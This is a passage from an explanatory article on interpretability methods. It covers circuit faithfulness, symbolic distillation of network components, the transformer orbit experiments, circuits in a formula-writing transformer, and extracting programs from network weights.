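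But a researcher could give this reply to any failure, so it needs evidence. The circuit must first be faithful on all the inputs the researcher originally claimed it covered. The kisses and necklaces came from the standard IOI prompts, so the researcher can't dismiss the failures on them as out of scope without narrowing the original claim.

There should also be independent evidence of a second mechanism, such as a circuit that works on the new inputs and fails on the old ones. The switch from names to letters meets this condition. The 86 pairs that transferred in only one direction are harder to interpret, because one circuit may contain the other. The narrower circuit might also lack a part that the network always uses but matters only on harder prompts.

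A single circuit that covers two kinds of input may combine two separate mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* mixed addition problems with questions about objects in boxes and searched for one circuit. That circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, while the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions. Of the joint circuit's connections, 98% also appeared in at least one of the circuits found for each task separately. The search had apparently combined two mechanisms, which could not be detected from the joint circuit's faithfulness scores.

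The study's remedy is to group prompts by which connections matter for each one, then find a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, this mostly separated the two variants without using their labels, although the study specified the number of groups. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits then clearly covered different variants. Random groups also produced some division of this kind in two of the seven, so the method is better at suggesting where a network switches circuits than at proving it.

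A researcher who knows where the switch occurs can include it in the explanation and test it like any other claim. If the hypothesis is that a network uses one circuit for names and another for letters, prompts about "Person Mary" and "Person John" would help show whether it responds to the names themselves or to the word "Person".

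## What happens when equation discovery is applied to neural networks?

In symbolic distillation, a researcher records the inputs and outputs of a trained neural network, or of one part of it, and searches for a formula that connects them. The search works as it does for physical data, but it isn't always clear whether the formula should describe the network or the world the network learned about.

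Suppose a researcher wants a formula for one component of a network, which takes two numbers and returns a third. The researcher runs the network on ordinary data and records a few thousand examples of the component's inputs and output. A program such as PySR finds formulas that fit these examples. The researcher replaces the component with one of them, so that the rest of the network receives the formula's output, and measures how much worse the whole network performs. This replacement resembles ablation, except that the new signal comes from a proposed explanation instead of an average or another prompt.

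### Forces inside a graph network

The method's best-known success comes from Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*. They simulated small groups of particles that push or pull on each other, then trained graph networks to predict each particle's acceleration. These networks have two learned parts, an edge model and a node model. The edge model takes a pair of particles and computes a list of numbers, called a message. The network adds up the messages that reach a particle, and the node model turns the total into an acceleration. The training data contain accelerations but no forces.

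There is a mathematical reason to look for forces in the messages. Let $\phi(v, e)$ be the node model's output for particle $v$ and total message $e$. Forces add, so (leaving mass aside) two messages together must have the same effect as the sum of their separate effects:

$$\phi(v,\, e_1 + e_2) = \phi(v, e_1) + \phi(v, e_2)$$

The node model must therefore be linear in the message. If a message has as many numbers as the force has components, and the node model can be inverted, then each message must be a linear transformation of the true force. A message of 100 numbers need not be one, because many different messages can produce the same acceleration.

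The experiments support this. For a force that falls with the square of the distance in two dimensions, Cranmer and colleagues fitted the messages as linear combinations of the true force components. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.004 when each message had 100 numbers and 0.993 when it had two. Symbolic regression on the short messages then recovered several force laws, including one that drops to zero when particles come close together.

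Splitting the problem also makes the search much easier. If the edge model and the node model each have a billion candidate formulas, a direct search on the raw data would involve $10^{18}$ combinations, while distilling the two models separately involves only two billion formulas.

In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) turned the procedure into a software package for PyTorch networks and repeated the particle experiments with four forces. Networks with 100-number messages predicted accelerations about as well as networks whose messages shrank to two numbers during training. But PySR found the right form for only four of the eight messages it examined in the 100-number networks, compared with all eight in the two-number networks. A form counted as right even if it had a stray constant or a missing direction. Prediction accuracy therefore did not indicate whether a network contained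 a component worth distilling.

Some of the formulas distilled from the messages also omit the mass of the particle being pulled, although the gravitational force between two particles is proportional to both masses. Tan and colleagues point out that an edge model can compute forces, which the node model divides by mass, or it can compute accelerations directly, in which case the receiving particle's mass cancels out. The missing mass suggests that these networks compute accelerations. The formula may therefore seem incomplete as a law of gravity, but it probably describes the network correctly.

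### Formulas that beat their networks

Cranmer and colleagues also distilled a formula from a network that predicts the density around a clump of dark matter, a quantity for which nobody knew the right formula. The distilled formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one scientists had designed by hand. The researchers then repeated the process, leaving the densest fifth of the clumps out of training. The network had a lower error than the formula on the training clumps (0.063 versus 0.081), but a higher error on the dense clumps left out (0.142 versus 0.089).

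Tan and colleagues got a similar result when they distilled a network trained on the Lorenz system. They hid the system's three variables by mixing them at random into ten. The network compressed these ten back to three with a linear layer, computed the rates of change with a small MLP, and expanded the result to ten again. They trained it on half of one long trajectory, then used PySR to replace the MLP with three formulas.

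On the other half of that trajectory, the formulas had about twice the network's squared error (15.7 against 8.2). Both errors were tiny compared with the variance of about 8,600. But the formulas did substantially better than the network on average over 200 new trajectories with random starting points. Tan and colleagues suggest that the MLP had overfitted to its one trajectory and learned piecewise rules that don't generalise.

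The formulas succeed at forecasting the Lorenz system, but they don't faithfully explain the network, because they don't reproduce the MLP's errors on the new trajectories. They leave out whatever piecewise rules the MLP had learned. They have the same defect as the image circuits that were usually right where the full classifier was wrong.

Even as a description of the Lorenz system, the formulas are only approximate. Two of the three contain products of three variables, while the Lorenz equations never multiply more than two together. Tan and colleagues attribute the differences from the true equations partly to the network's choice of coordinates, which could be any linear mixture of the original three. But a linear change of coordinates can't introduce products of three variables, so by the standard of exact recovery those two formulas are wrong.

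Some of the formulas' advantage probably comes from the researchers' choices rather than from the network. PySR could use only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so it could return only polynomials, and the Lorenz equations are polynomials. The MLP is piecewise linear and extrapolates in straight lines beyond its training data. Choosing PySR's operators built in knowledge of the answer, as choosing a good library does for SINDy.

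SymTorch can also retrain the rest of a network around a formula, which reduced the error on the original trajectory from 15.7 to 12.7. Retraining makes sense for building a better forecaster, but it is a risky way to test an explanation because the surrounding layers may learn to compensate for a bad formula. Faithfulness should therefore be judged by the loss before retraining.

### Distilling a language model

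Tan and colleagues next treated a whole language model as a single component. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert temperatures, and count the 1s in a string of six digits. PySR then looked for the function from the numbers in the question to the number in the answer. The correct formula was on the Pareto front for every task except counting, but PySR's scoring rule always preferred something else. For multiplication it chose

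$$\hat y = x_0 x_1 + \frac{x_1}{1.66 - 31.3\sin x_0}$$

Tan and colleagues take the front to mean that the model is mostly right but makes some systematic errors, and that the extra terms describe those errors. The multiplication formula is hard to accept as such a description, because it predicts a wrong answer for every pair of three-digit numbers. Its denominator never exceeds 33 in absolute value, so the extra term is always at least 3 in absolute value. For 484 × 726, the predicted answer is about 165 too low. A likelier explanation is that the fraction becomes huge whenever $\sin x_0$ is near 0.05, which lets the formula fit a few very bad answers. Testing whether the formula predicts the model's mistakes on new multiplications would settle the question.

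Even a formula that passed this test would not describe how the model multiplies. To get closer to the steps, the researcher has to distil a part of the model rather than the whole.

Tan and colleagues applied equation discovery to the MLP layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, though their aim was to make the model faster. Each of its 28 MLP layers takes in 1,536 numbers per token, which is far too many for PySR, so they compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to eight. They did this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. PySR then fitted one formula to each of the eight outputs. They also ran the original layer with compressed inputs and outputs to measure the damage from compression alone, and skipped the layer altogether as a further control.

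They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability. The intact model's perplexity was 10.8. The table shows how much it rose as they replaced more layers, starting with those that mattered least.

| Layers replaced | Formulas | Compression only | Layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
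| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

When one layer is replaced, nearly all of the drop in performance comes from the compression, and swapping the compressed layer for formulas adds nothing to it. The same is true when two or three layers are replaced. But on the scale used to score circuits, where skipping the layer scores 0 and the intact layer scores 1, the formulas score only 0.21 and the compressed layer 0.20. The compression's 32 and eight directions evidently miss most of what the layer contributes, and even a perfect formula for the compressed signals couldn't recover it.

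Tan and colleagues say that formulas and compression raise perplexity by nearly the same amount at most settings, but this stops being true after three layers have been replaced. Beyond that point the formulas do better than the layers they imitate, perhaps because they give less extreme outputs when earlier replacements have distorted their inputs. Among the individual layers, layer 1, the second from the bottom, is also an exception. Compression alone raised perplexity there by 4.8, while the formulas raised it by 1,982.

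Replacing four layers with formulas made the model 9.8% faster, which is a respectable gain. The formulas are less useful as explanations, because each variable is a mixture of 1,536 unlabelled numbers. Knowing that one mixture is multiplied by another doesn't help much until somebody finds out what the mixtures represent.

### The orbit experiments

The particle networks had a component that could represent a force. Ordinary transformers have no such component, and Vafa and colleagues tested whether one would learn Newton's mechanics just by predicting orbits. They trained it on ten million simulated sequences, each recording the positions of planets orbiting a sun every week or every six months. The transformer received these positions as tokens, with each coordinate divided into 7,000 bins.

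Vafa and colleagues tested how the trained transformer behaves on new tasks instead of looking inside it, arguing that the internals of large models are hard to understand and may not reflect what a model does with new data. A learner that sees only a few examples has to guess the rest, and its guesses show which situations it treats as alike. The researchers created 100 small tasks in which the right output depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which are all one needs to apply Newton's laws. After training briefly on each task, the transformer often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

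The force experiment was a more specific version of this test. The researchers first trained the transformer further on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and gave PySR the transformer's predictions along with the two masses and the distance. PySR produced a different wrong law for each of five samples, and three of the five don't include the distance.

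Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it had a separate law for each sample. The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they all describe the same retrained network. If the network's predictions depend on something other than the masses and the distance, no short formula in those three variables will fit well, and PySR may return a different poorly fitting formula each time. The transformer did not extrapolate by Newton's law under either interpretation, but only Vafa and colleagues' implies that it used several laws.

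The same study offers a clue about what such models learn instead. Models trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. The models had apparently kept only as much of the board as their training task required. Similarly, a model can predict a planet's next position without representing force explicitly.

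Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in the way the transformer received its data, and changed three things. They began with the coordinates. Cutting space into bins gives each bin its own token, and before training nothing tells the network that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In the transformer that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe could recover a token's true coordinate with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. In smaller experiments on sine waves, the error of this internal map followed

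$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers.

This let small errors build up as the network fed its own predictions back in, and the simulated planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to tolerate such errors. With the noise tuned, plain numbers worked better than bins at every size of training set. Without noise, they could do worse than bins on large training sets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

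Even then, the network's activations matched Kepler's ellipses better than Newton's forces. Only the third change, cutting the number of visible past positions from 100 to two, reversed this. Two positions are a natural choice because Newton's law is a second-order equation. For short time steps $\Delta t$ and a planet of unit mass, it gives

$$\mathbf r_{i+1} \approx 2\,\mathbf r_i - \mathbf r_{i-1} + \Delta t^2\, \mathbf F_i$$

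where $\mathbf r_i$ is the position at step $i$ and $\mathbf F_i$ the force. A network that sees only two positions can carry them forward in a straight line, and what it still has to add is roughly the force.

But rearranging this equation shows that the force is approximately a weighted sum of three successive positions, which are the network's two inputs and its prediction. A linear probe could therefore find the force in any network that stores these positions accurately, even if the network doesn't compute a force to make its prediction.

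The two studies don't contradict each other. Vafa and colleagues measured the behaviour of a large transformer after retraining it for new tasks, while Liu and colleagues measured what was present inside small transformers trained on simpler orbits. Nobody has yet combined these approaches by training the two-position network on a few forces and checking whether it extrapolates by Newton's law. If it did, that would be much better evidence than a probe provides that the network had found a force it could use.

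Changing the activations would be another good test, and researchers have done this in a far more complicated physical model. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) found a feature inside Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast that becomes active around tropical cyclones. Strengthening the feature made the forecast storm stronger, and weakening it made the storm weaker. The altered winds and pressures also stayed physically consistent with each other.

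### Circuits in a transformer that writes formulas

A network that performs symbolic regression provides direct evidence on how far to trust probes. That network, NeSymReS, is a transformer that reads data points and writes a formula one token at a time. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) searched its encoder, the half that reads the data, for the attention heads and MLP layers needed to produce each operator, such as a sine or a logarithm. Their search evolved a population of candidate circuits, favouring small ones that still performed well.

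Of the 28 circuits found, 13 passed tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality. One circuit for sine has 57 components. Replacing everything outside this circuit with its average left "sin" among the network's top three choices for every test formula that needed it, while replacing the circuit itself removed "sin" from the top three in every case.

But the circuits take up between 40% and 78% of the model, which makes the second result less impressive. Replacing half of a network would probably stop it from doing most things, so random circuits of the same size would be a useful comparison. Van Breda and Acar think the circuits are this large because NeSymReS has only about 20 tokens, which forces it to spread its computation across many shared parts. Finding the circuits shows where the network does its computation, but not how it recognises an oscillation in the data.

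The researchers then trained probes on components inside and outside the circuits. Accuracy was slightly higher inside, but it was also high outside, and the difference was statistically significant only for the logarithm. The probes could therefore easily identify the operator from components that the network could do without, which is a reason to interpret the orbit probes cautiously.

### From weights to programs

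A more ambitious goal is to recover a computer program that describes the whole procedure a network follows. Eric Michaud and colleagues introduced an early system of this kind, MIPS, in 2024. It works on recurrent networks, approximating the network's continuous internal state by a small set of integers and then using symbolic regression to find the rules that update them. This suits tasks with whole numbers but not those whose intermediate values are continuous.

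*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a transformer designed for the purpose. This Discrete Transformer keeps each intermediate result as a separate number instead of adding everything into a shared running total. Each attention head ends up copying one number from one position, and each small MLP normally reads two numbers and returns one. Early in training, a component reads a blend of many numbers, but training gradually narrows the blend to a single choice.

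The researchers then translate the parts one by one. They test whether each attention head always attends to the position a fixed number of steps back, or always to the largest or smallest recent value. They use PySR to find a formula for each MLP. They then assemble these pieces into a short Python program, working backwards from the output.

On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted programs had an accuracy of 1.00 on 20, while MIPS reached that accuracy on 21. The extracted programs also had small errors on five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS can't handle. They failed most clearly on a simulation of motion in a magnetic field, with an accuracy of only 2%. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules PySR's usual operators can't express, so the success rate applies only to problems that suit the method.

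One of their programs also shows how a correct formula can misdescribe the steps. The task is XOR on the last two bits of a sequence. If $x$ is the present bit and $p$ the previous one, algebra reduces the program to

$$y = x + p - 2xp$$

This is exactly right, but the program itself is messier. Two attention heads both fetch the previous bit. Call their copies $p_1$ and $p_2$. An MLP combines $x$ with $p_1$, and the output then adds up four numbers:

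$$m = 3.57\,(p_1 - 0.41)(x - 0.41) - 0.61$$

$$y = -0.56\,m + 0.17\,x + 0.07\,p_1 + 0.10\,p_2$$

The simplified formula treats the two copies as one variable, so it can't predict what happens when a researcher ablates one of the heads. Suppose both bits are 1, so the answer should be 0. Setting $p_2$ to zero changes the output from about 0 to −0.1, which still rounds to 0, but setting $p_1$ to zero changes it to about 1.1, which rounds to 1. The longer program predicts both results. Simplifying it made it easier to read but removed the information an engineer would need to edit the network.

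The same problem can affect any distilled component, but it is more limited in smaller ones. A two-input MLP has few intermediate steps that a formula could miss, whereas a formula for a whole language model's arithmetic is compatible with almost any procedure inside the model.

Zhang and colleagues also made their network reach the same answers by different steps. In a task modelled on a spring, their network normally computes each output as $y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$. When they hid the two most recent outputs, it learned $y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$, which follows from substituting the first rule into itself. In another task, the network has to return the larger of the last two numbers. It usually does this with an MLP, which takes the previous number and, if the current number is larger, adds the difference. When the researchers removed the MLPs before training, an attention head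 learned to find the larger number and copy it. Symbolic regression on the outputs could return the same formula for the networks with and without MLPs, but disabling the MLPs would break only the network that has them.
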